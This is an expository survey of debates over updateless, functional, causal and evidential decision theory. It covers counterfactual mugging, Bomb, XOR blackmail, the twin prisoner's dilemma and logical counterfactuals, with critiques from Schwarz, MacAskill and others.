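A SPEDT agent would do better to look and then take one box whatever it saw. But Everitt and colleagues allow only time-consistent policies, which the agent would still choose at each later step, and a SPEDT agent would no longer choose this one after seeing the contents. A UDT1.1 agent would stick to this policy, so looking makes no difference to its choice. Everitt and colleagues count being indifferent about whether to look, and then taking one box, as the winning move.

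They prove that the distinction between acts and policies disappears for CDT. Causal interventions on future acts provide no evidence about the present, so an agent that updates makes the same predictions whether it considers its next act or its whole future policy. Their sequential CDT agent doesn't mind looking, and it takes both boxes whether or not it looks.

### Forerunners

Several philosophers had defended parts of this approach before Dai. Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from around 1990, says that an agent can rationally carry out a plan it has adopted even if it would choose differently when considering its remaining options afresh. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating the choice of overall policies in 1994. They also mention Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who applied the idea to a problem with infinitely many decisions in 2004. The most similar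 theory is Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory of 2010, in which an agent follows the strategy that was best by its initial credences. Meacham excluded policies that would make a reliable predictor wrong, such as taking one transparent box only when the million is missing. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by having the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. Meacham's agent, like Dai's, doesn't need to have made a plan beforehand. If it first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed, it can still consider which plan it would have made, whereas a resolute agent has no earlier plan to carry out.

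## Arguments for and against acting on one's earlier beliefs

Dai's and Meacham's agents both pay Omega because of a plan they may never have made. When they pay, they already know they lost the coin toss, so it isn't obvious why their credences from before the toss should still matter.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version of counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. Omega asks for $10 on heads, and the prize on tails is $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

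### Three arguments for paying

The simplest argument for acting on one's earlier beliefs assumes that a good way of deciding leaves the agents who use it better off. Agents that pay Omega average $45 a game and agents that refuse average nothing, so by this standard paying is better. In *Functional Decision Theory* (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) rely mainly on an argument of this kind. They say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted, and that it would be strange if a different theory of rationality were the correct one.

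Another argument is based on commitment. An agent that could bind itself to pay before the toss would do so. It already knew that the coin might land heads, and its plan allowed for this, so it should now do what it would have bound itself to do. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) adds that a CDT agent has to pay to have fewer options. In this game, it would give up to $45 beforehand for a device that forced it to hand over the $10. An agent that pays without being forced gets the same benefit without the device and, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, without needing an opportunity to commit.

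One might object that the agent should simply update on what it sees, which in ordinary problems is consistent with sticking to the best plan. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reviews a theorem that an agent whose preferences before and after an observation are consistent can always be represented as a Bayesian updater. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves that a decision rule that is best under a prior is also best after updating that prior, except perhaps on data with probability zero. Omega's game is an exception because the agent's response to heads affects its payoff on tails, so it has to choose between updating and sticking to the best plan.

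The last argument is that a theory is defective if it recommends replacing itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call such a theory "in some sense inconsistent", and note that CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. They say that an earlier stage of an agent trusts a later stage if the earlier one wouldn't prefer to modify the later one, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties have no motive to change them over time.

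UDT1.1 provably passes the test of never strictly preferring to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two have equal value, and UDT1.1 has already compared all the policies, so it has no reason to strictly prefer the one that involves self-modification. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, so the agent doesn't have to trust a later self that will do new thinking.

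UDT1 makes a fresh decision for each input, but as the choice between $10 and $20 showed, it can get stuck on the worse option because it expects to choose that option elsewhere too. An agent stuck this way would do better to change itself into a UDT1.1 agent.

One of Demski and colleagues' theorems about UDT1 assumes that such traps don't arise, which they call a bold and unjustifiable assumption. Another lets the agent be unsure what it will do later, as long as it knows that it will follow UDT1. But this theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response, and it still needs an assumption that the agent's choices fit together. The agent must also estimate the value of its best choice accurately before knowing which choice that is, which they compare to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding the move.

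These theorems show that updateless agents can endorse themselves under idealised conditions. They don't show that every self-endorsing theory is updateless, or that self-endorsement is enough to make a theory correct. A rule that required an agent to do something foolish and never change the rule would also be self-endorsing.

### All-upside and mixed-upside cases

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in which updateless reasoning seems beneficial. In an "all-upside" case, the agent gains in the situation it is in. In a "mixed-upside" case, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes exist when it chooses.

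Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If the agent treats the prediction as settled and then chooses, it takes both boxes. A predictor that understands this leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that commits to one box without using the prediction gets $1,000,000, and no other version of the agent has to lose anything.

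Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case because the agent that sees heads loses $10 to benefit the self that would have seen tails. Whether this is a good trade depends on the prior, as the No-mega variant showed.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a policy of paying has almost no downside, although someone already in town would save money by not paying. If the driver is never wrong about who will pay, nobody benefits from a policy of refusing. If the driver is sometimes wrong, a few people who would refuse get a free ride, so a policy of paying becomes a gamble, though a very good one.

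The argument from results is strongest in all-upside cases, where updateless agents end up richer even if one counts only the branch that happened. In counterfactual mugging, the $45 average includes a branch the agent knows it isn't in, so someone who doubts that this branch still matters has no reason to accept the average as a measure of success.

The commitment argument covers both kinds of case, but only for agents that consider the game before the coin toss. At that point the gains and losses are all still possible, so even an updateful agent wants to commit in advance. An agent that first hears of the game after the coin lands heads never had this opportunity. The argument applies to that agent only with a further premise, that an agent should keep commitments it would have made but didn't.

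The argument from self-endorsement has the same limit. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday. It will make itself pay in games where Omega makes its prediction after Monday, because the rewrite can influence those predictions. It has no reason to make itself pay in games where Omega made its prediction earlier, so it will replace CDT with something other than UDT.

A commenter on Demski's post argued that self-endorsement nevertheless forces an agent to be fully updateless. If someone offers an agent the chance to become a payer before tomorrow's game, ordinary expected utility favours accepting. The commenter thought it was a waste of time to study theories that fail this test, since an AI wouldn't keep them for long. Demski wasn't so sure, because it is unclear how an agent could be fully updateless about mathematical facts. He thought researchers might have to settle for the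 all-upside gains, or give up self-endorsement and look for another way to get what people wanted from it.

Even a fully updateless agent doesn't ignore everything it learns. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where the agent initially considers every bias equally likely. Omega tosses the coin several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is 11/12. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after this particular demonstration, paying is worth (1/12) × $100 − (11/12) × $10, or about −$0.83, and UDT1.1 refuses. If Omega instead bases the chance of a prize on how likely the agent is to pay across all the demonstrations it might have seen, UDT1.1 pays as if the coin were fair. The agent uses the evidence in the first case because Omega's prediction also depends on it.

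### Whether doing well makes a choice rational

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He grants that it can be better to be the kind of agent that refuses to pay blackmailers, but he denies that this makes the act of refusing rational.

In one of Schwarz's cases, a man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and he can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain that he will never face a similar threat. Functional decision theory tells him to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove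 its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

Schwarz also argues that which agents do better depends on how one measures success. Among people facing the blackmailer, those who pay do much better. Those who would refuse do better only if one also counts how rarely they are blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but argues that FDT may still not be the best design. An environment could punish agents for following FDT. An engineer could also build a CDT agent so proud that it would rather be ruined than give in, which would deter blackmailers just as well. This agent would have different desires from an ordinary CDT agent but follow the same decision theory.

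Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the problem at hand. This excludes environments that punish agents just for using FDT. Schwarz replies that "depends" needs a definition, and that he sees no neutral one on which FDT always does at least as well as its rivals.

He also describes a case in which FDT seems to do badly by any measure. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a childless life is worth 100 to him, a life with children 80 and not existing 0. If he thinks there is a 0.3 chance that he wouldn't exist had FDT recommended childlessness, that recommendation is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70, which is less than the 80 from having children. FDT therefore tells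 him to have children, even though he already exists and would be 20 better off without them.

A commenter answered that the father must have had the same reason, and the grandfather too, and that the story becomes contradictory if every generation depends on the one before. This objection holds only if the son's choice is certain to match the father's. Schwarz had in mind a case where the match is only probable, and he saw no statistical sense in which FDT agents would do better there.

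Another commenter offered a more general defence, which a reader passed on to Schwarz. In this defence, the person facing the blackmailer might be a hypothetical version of the man, whose reaction determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He could see what the commenter probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to rational choice.

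### Bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) includes a starker example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

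MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left because, if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have too, so Left would almost certainly be empty and the agent would save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. Taking Left violates what MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent that is certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best result. He thinks any plausible theory must satisfy this principle.

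Judged by the agent's earlier beliefs, Left is the better policy unless avoiding the death is worth more than about $10²⁶. An agent that would take Left even on seeing a bomb has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent that would take Right pays $100 almost every time. People who drive across town to save $100 accept a far larger risk of dying. But an agent that sees the bomb knows that taking Left will kill it, while drivers don't usually know when they set off that they will be in a fatal accident.

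Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's post that UDT has a clear standard of success, expected utility by the prior. Demski thinks a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate is part of that specification, so one should judge a policy by how it does across all the agents who might go through the procedure, and taking Left is optimal by that standard.

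MacAskill had already considered this standard and found it unconvincing. Suppose someone's prior was that they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but they have since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. MacAskill thought the prior would favour avocado. Demski replies that "choose whichever you turn out to like" has a higher prior expected utility than "choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best policy by the prior does require some agents to take the bomb.

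*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by stressing that the choice and the prediction depend on the same decision procedure. MacAskill accepts this dependence for the sake of argument, but asks why it should sway someone who can see the bomb.

A different commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty box, the prediction isn't evidence of what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, so UDT recommends Right. If it saw a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish agent might then reason that taking Left will kill it if it is real, and that its choice doesn't matter if it is the simulation, so it should take Right. The commenter thought that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to complete histories of the world without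 marking any one copy as "me". On this view, Bomb is a difficulty for applying UDT to people, but perhaps not for designing an artificial agent, which needn't be selfish in this way.

### Agreement with one's earlier self

Both the commitment argument and the argument from self-endorsement treat a conflict between an agent's earlier and later choices as a fault. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) discusses a challenge to this idea that the philosopher David Christensen raised in 1991. Suppose a wife's credence that it will rain is 0.8 and her husband's is 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a bet that pays $100 if it rains, for $80, and buys the same bet from him for $60. Their joint account loses $20 whether or not it rains. Neither need be irrational, since they may have started from different reasonable priors. Replacing the husband with the wife a day later turns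 the example into a Dutch book against one person over time. Christensen concluded that such a loss needn't indicate irrationality either.

Miller disagrees, arguing that there is no principled reason to count a guaranteed loss against an agent's rationality only when it comes from simultaneous bets. According to Miller, simultaneous bets, bets over time and bets with two people can guarantee a loss only when there is a Byzantine failure, a computer science term for an uncorrected fault that makes part of a system give arbitrary values. But an agent that refuses to pay Omega needn't have any such fault. It updates correctly, and its earlier self could have predicted exactly what it would believe after heads.

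Christensen's view also creates a problem for those who refuse to pay. Christensen accepts the rule that agents should update by conditional probability, but according to Miller, the leading support for that rule comes from Dutch book arguments over time. Someone who dismisses all demands for consistency over time therefore needs another reason to update at all.

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion about consistency by considering actions. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* (2021) discusses Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, in which the open box is empty and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. The agent wins $25 or loses $75 by betting that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 by betting that it was wrong.

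| Plan | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on a right prediction | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on a wrong prediction | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on a right prediction | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on a wrong prediction | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right, so it expects to bet on that later. If it is also confident that it will take one box, CDT favours taking one, because one box brings $125 and two would bring $25. Yet the plan in the last row pays $50 more than the plan in the first row, whatever the predictor foresaw. If the agent could choose a whole plan at once, CDT would therefore reject the first-row plan, which the agent ends up carrying out.

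Schwarz sees no flaw in this, because the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. Two prisoners who inform on each other may wish they had both stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about alone.

The example also shows that following a plan isn't valuable in itself. An agent that followed the plan in the last row would almost certainly lose $25, because the predictor would have foreseen two-boxing. An agent using UDT1.1 takes this into account when it compares plans, so it chooses the plan in the first row from the start and never has a reason to depart from it.

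### Attempts to dissolve the dispute

The two sides still disagree strongly. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critical essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reports that very few academic decision theorists accept the theory. Some writers think the two sides are answering different questions.

MacAskill suggested in 2019 that CDT could evaluate dispositions as well as acts. It could then recommend being the sort of person who cooperates, while still counting each act of cooperation as a mistake. Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) makes the related proposal that an agent should commit, as early as possible, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Updateless advice then describes what this general commitment requires. On this view, someone who takes the box with the bomb is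 keeping a commitment made by their past self, and needn't claim that the act is rational.

On this reading, the act may be irrational by ordinary standards, as critics say, but agents should still prepare themselves to perform it, as FDT's defenders say. Schmied says the practical recommendations are the same as FDT's, but the reason for paying now depends on having made the commitment. Under UDT, an agent should pay Omega even if it has never thought about commitments, whereas this reading gives such an agent no reason to pay. Schmied admits that whether people could keep the commitment with a bomb in front of them is an empirical question. With several agents, there is also a danger that they will race to commit first.

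Schmied offers the reading mainly as common ground and doesn't think it ultimately succeeds. One reader proposed that the rational algorithm to adopt doesn't always output the rational act, much as the best moral rules may not always prescribe the best act. Schmied replied that FDT and UDT make the stronger claim that the seemingly irrational act is correct, and that this claim is true. Schmied thinks defending it requires metaphysics, and *Decision theory and metaphysics*, an overview of Schmied's series of posts, promises an argument that the necessary metaphysics is true.

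*You're Not One "You"*, a post from the blog MidWittgenstein, instead divides the agent into several agents. In its example, someone wins $2 on heads if a predictor foresees that they would pay $1 on tails. The post then splits this person's role among three people. Alice accepts the game, Bob receives the $2 on heads, and Clare is asked to pay the $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Alice wants Clare to pay, because the game is worth 50 cents on average to the people she cares about. Clare has no reason to pay, and nobody would call her irrational for refusing.

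The post argues that a person before the toss, after heads and after tails may be related in the same way. FDT maximises expected value as judged before the toss, while EDT maximises it as judged at the time of choosing. Each theory does best by its own measure, so arguing for either one from its results is circular. The author prefers EDT but concedes that this doesn't show EDT is right. Using decision theory requires first settling whose expectations to maximise, and the author doubts that there is an objective answer.

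A commenter replied with the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and one that always refuses gets nothing. Here the argument from results isn't circular, because the payer is richer by the standards of all three selves. The commenter took this to show a limit on how far an agent can regard its counterfactual selves as strangers. In counterfactual mugging, however, the self that sees heads is still $10 poorer for paying.

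## Treating the output of one's own algorithm as something one controls

In counterfactual mugging, the version of the agent that would have won Omega's prize never exists. When a program has a copy running in another room, however, both exist, and each must decide how the other's choice relates to its own.

### Two copies of one program

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a deterministic program receive the same input and play a game once. Each can cooperate or defect, and each cares only about its own winnings. They can't communicate, but both know that they are copies. *Functional Decision Theory* uses these payoffs for each player:

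| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the copy's choice replaces the forecast. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

The copies will certainly choose alike, so each will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000. An EDT agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's. Given that it cooperates, its credence that the copy cooperates is 1, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. A CDT agent ignores this correlation because neither copy can influence the other. If p is its credence that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. Two CDT copies therefore both defect and get $1,000 each.

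On another reading, what the program returns on this input is a single mathematical fact, and both choices follow from it. The agent considers what would happen if the program returned "cooperate" and concludes that both copies would cooperate. Wei Dai's theory treats the copy's choice as a logical consequence of the program's output, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), from 2010, and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT).

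This reading gives the same answer as EDT in the twin case, but it doesn't treat every correlation alike. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a predictor to two distant calculators working on the same sum, like the Mayan and Chinese machines described earlier. They say the behaviour of two such systems "subjunctively depends" on the function both compute. The dependence weakens if one of them might make an error, but it doesn't disappear. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute what the agent will decide, so an FDT agent ignores the correlation between smoking and the lesion, and smokes.

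Even CDT treats the two cases differently if the agent can commit itself in advance. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing before the predictor examines it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would refuse to bind itself not to smoke, because doing so would not change its risk of cancer. Once the predictor has made her forecast, though, CDT no longer treats the cases differently.

### Adding a node for the algorithm's output

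Altair describes how a TDT agent represents the dependence. The agent starts with a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It looks for events that result from the same calculation and adds a "logical node" for the result, with arrows to each of those events. One of these nodes represents the output of the agent's own decision algorithm. The agent uses this node as its decision node and otherwise calculates as CDT does, cutting any arrows into the node and comparing its possible values.

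The other player may not be a copy. Suppose the agent assigns probability r to its opponent running the same algorithm, and thinks that any other opponent's choice is independent of its own. With the payoffs above, cooperating is worth r × $1,000,000 − $1,000 more than defecting, so the agent cooperates if r is above 0.001. If the four payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the same order of preference, r would have to be above one half. A TDT agent defects against an opponent that always cooperates.

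FDT's rule makes the logical node explicit:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P stands for the agent's credences, x for its observations, and G for a graph of how changing any variable, including a logical one, would affect the others. The expression after "do" represents the agent's own output in its model. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets a variable from outside instead of treating its value as evidence. CDT uses it to set the physical act, while FDT uses it to set the output wherever something computes it. The agent uses x to identify which output it is setting, but doesn't condition on x.

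Because x is part of the node, two copies with different inputs compute different outputs. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) shows why the inputs matter. In its example, a thousand identical deterministic agents may each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million and the volunteers get nothing. With identical inputs, either all of them volunteer and lose $1 each or none does, so they shouldn't volunteer.

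If each agent has a serial number, an agent that sets only the output for its own number probably treats the other outputs as independent and doesn't volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent sets its whole policy, much as UDT1.1 does. The agents can then pick a policy under which exactly one number volunteers, which is worth about $999,000 on average to an agent that doesn't yet know its number. Many policies tie for best, so these agents, like Dai's numbered copies, have to break ties in the same way. The unlucky volunteer is in much the same position as an agent that pays Omega.

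### Separating updatelessness from logical causation

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues separate using mechanised causal graphs. In these graphs, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor bases her prediction on the kind of agent she examines.

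The three theories then calculate the expected utility of an option as follows:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, observations]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

CDT's intervention cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the act provides no information about the prediction. FDT intervenes further back, at a point that affects both the act and the prediction, and does not condition on the agent's observations. But a CDT agent could also intervene further back and ignore its observations without using any logical variables. It would choose its decision rule based on ordinary physical causation, and would one-box because the rule was already in place when the predictor examined it.

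The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what else FDT needs. Suppose both copies compile their policies from the same source code. A physical intervention on one agent's compiled policy leaves the twin's unchanged, so even an updateless CDT agent defects. A logical intervention changes how the code compiles everywhere, so it also changes the twin's policy. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

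| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, the answer depends only on whether the agent updates, while in the twin case it depends only on how the agent understands the link between the copies.

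Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in every column, and its probabilities are easier to obtain. An EDT agent could estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents, and a CDT agent could use an experiment that assigns acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that no one yet knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would happen if its source code compiled differently everywhere. They therefore think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

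### XOR blackmail

The evidential and interventional readings give different answers in XOR blackmail. ("XOR" means that exactly one of two statements is true.) In a well-known version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or if she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

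Given that she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000. Given that she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because her payment has no effect on the termites.

Suppose one house in ten has termites, and compare 1,000 homeowners who would pay with 1,000 who would refuse:

| | Houses with termites | Letters received | Total paid to the predictor |
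|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | 100 | 900 | $900,000 |
| Would refuse | 100 | 100 | $0 |

A policy of paying changes who gets a letter, but not who has termites. That policy costs each homeowner $100,900 on average, compared with $100,000 for a policy of refusing, so FDT recommends refusing. Updateless EDT also recommends refusing, because before the letter arrives, a homeowner's policy is no evidence about termites. The bad advice to pay comes from conditioning on the payment after updating on the letter.

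MacDermott and colleagues suggest that, intuitively, updateful FDT would also disagree with EDT here. Whether it does depends on how the intervention handles the letter, whose arrival is a consequence of what her algorithm returns. If she sets the output to "pay" but still takes the letter as given, she must conclude that her house has no termites, and paying looks better again. She can favor not paying only if she holds the condition of the house fixed or stops taking the letter as given.

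### Four ways to intervene on a logical fact

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026), a post that tries to define FDT's intervention more exactly, treats this as a general problem. An act's physical effects are in the future, so an agent can't have observed them when it chooses, but it can have observed the effects of a logical cause. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, the person who has reached town is observing a consequence of the fact that their algorithm pays.

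A definition therefore has to specify whether the agent forgets downstream facts before it sets the output, and whether it cuts the links coming into the output from other facts. A hitchhiker who forgets being in town pays, because paying gets them rescued, while one who remembers takes the rescue for granted and keeps the money.

The post tests the cutting of links with a logical version of XOR blackmail. Early in its life, before it has heard of updatelessness, an agent proves that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't a logical cause of survival. The agent has received no letter, so it has no observation to set aside.

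| Cut incoming links? | Forget downstream facts? | Pays in Parfit's hitchhiker? | Burns the $10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (this is EDT) | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The post gives the answers about burning the $10 only for the two definitions that forget. These definitions differ only in whether they cut incoming links, so the correlation between burning and surviving must come through those links. If the same is true for the other two definitions, their answers in the last column follow.

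Only an agent using the definition in the last row both pays the driver and keeps the $10, and the post uses that definition in its best-guess version of FDT. But the post leaves open whether keeping the $10 is right. Someone with strong evidential intuitions might burn it, while someone else might keep it because, before finding the proof, they would have wanted to commit to keeping it. It is also unclear whether an agent could ever prove such a statement without a causal link between burning and surviving, so the case is weaker evidence against EDT than the termite letter.

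All four definitions except EDT need a graph showing which logical facts are upstream of which. The post suggests inferring the arrows from conditional independence, as statisticians do with physical causes. But different graphs can fit the same independence facts, and the method doesn't work on facts the agent already knows, because its credences in them no longer vary. To apply the method to those facts, the agent would have to return to an earlier state of its beliefs or somehow erase what it has worked out.

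Another suggestion avoids this by counting two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share parts, so that a combined proof is shorter than two separate ones. A commenter noted that this captures only positive dependence. Credences can also be negatively dependent, with one fact making another less likely, but a proof of one fact can't make another harder to prove.

### An impossible penalty

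The post also gives new cases against CDT. In one, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy may press a green button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press and loses $1 for each copy that presses, so it gains $997 if all three press.

A CDT agent holds the other two copies' choices fixed. If both press, it has already won the prize and can save $1 by not pressing. If neither presses, pressing alone costs $1 and wins nothing. Its own press would help only if exactly one of the others pressed, which is impossible, so it doesn't press.

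The difficulty depends on the agent being certain that the copies match. As commenters pointed out, a CDT agent with some doubt about this would press. A 0.1% chance that exactly one of the others presses is enough to offset the $1 cost. If the copies could randomise independently, the best policy would be to press with probability of about 0.9995, and a CDT agent would then have no reason to deviate, although never pressing would also be stable.

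In a variation, pressing is free, but the agent loses $1 if exactly one copy presses. This penalty deters a CDT agent that expects the others not to press, although three identical programs can never incur it. The post acknowledges that FDT also considers logically impossible situations, and argues only that FDT's seem more reasonable than CDT's.

### When two systems compute the same function

FDT's answers depend on which other systems compute the agent's decision function. MacAskill argues in his critique, the source of the Bomb case, that there may be no fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. The only difference is in how people read the display, and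 it seems odd that what an agent should do could depend on that.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases between a lesion and a predictor. Suppose a physical trait makes people likely to one-box and separately causes a million dollars to be in the box. Under FDT this is a mere correlation, so the theory recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the trait works through another person, who sees it, infers that the agent will one-box and puts in the money. This person is making a prediction, so FDT seems to recommend one-boxing, even though the money still depends on the same trait. If the person used more and more detail about the agent's brain, FDT's advice would have to change at some point, and it is hard to see where.

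Defenders can say that dependence comes in degrees, as it does with an unreliable calculator. That explains how an imperfect model of the agent can still count, but not what makes something a model of the agent. Altair had already listed where to place logical nodes as an open problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares define subjunctive dependence as holding when several implementations of the same function must give identical results for logical rather than causal reasons. They concede that a full specification of FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar.

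### Supposing that a program returns what it doesn't

Their paper also says that FDT needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input, so an FDT agent that considers any other output is supposing something mathematically false. A conditional that starts from such a supposition, such as "if this program returned 1" about a program that provably returns 0, is called a counterpossible. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek treats the lack of a satisfactory theory of counterpossibles as one of FDT's main challenges, separate from its counterintuitive advice.

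On the standard philosophical account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the possible worlds most like ours where A is true. There are no possible worlds where a mathematical falsehood is true, so every counterpossible is true by default. "If my algorithm returned 'defect', I would get $1,000" and "If my algorithm returned 'defect', I would get a trillion dollars" would both be true, so an agent can't compare its options using conditionals like these. It also can't add the falsehood to its mathematical beliefs, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction.

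The difficulty isn't limited to FDT. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) describes a customer who sues a delivery robot for breaking its promise to take the shortest route. The pizza took an hour, and the customer has found a route that would have taken 15 minutes. The robot replies that the customer's route would have taken six hours. If the robot is deterministic, taking that route was logically impossible for it, so no one can check the claim against what happened.

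A CDT agent that is a deterministic program also considers acts it can't perform, but it can suppose that something interferes between its program and its motors, which leaves mathematics unchanged. An FDT agent has to suppose that the program itself returns a different output. This would change a mathematical fact, so the agent also needs to know which other mathematical facts would change. For example, if 6,288 + 1,048 were 7,337 instead of 7,336, it isn't clear whether 6,289 + 1,048 would be 7,338 or still 7,337.

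Yudkowsky and Soares call finding the structure of these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but elsewhere describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2026) disagrees in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. The title alludes to the fable in which mice agree that someone should bell the cat, but none of them can. Taylor thinks the counterfactuals that FDT needs don't exist, so the theory is ill-defined.

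Taylor's target is the computational logical counterfactual, which supposes that a program halts when it doesn't, that it fails to halt when it does, or that it returns something other than what it returns. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example of a consistent mathematical theory that proves every true statement about a program halting and about what it returns. If a program returns 0, such a theory proves this, and so proves that the program doesn't return 1. FDT's formula needs a computational logical counterfactual for every act except the one the agent chooses.

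Taylor separates the claim that these counterfactuals don't exist from the weaker claim that defining them is philosophically hard. The weaker claim looks hard to deny. Pearl could explain how experiments reveal physical causes, but there is no experiment in which a program returns an output other than the one it actually returns.

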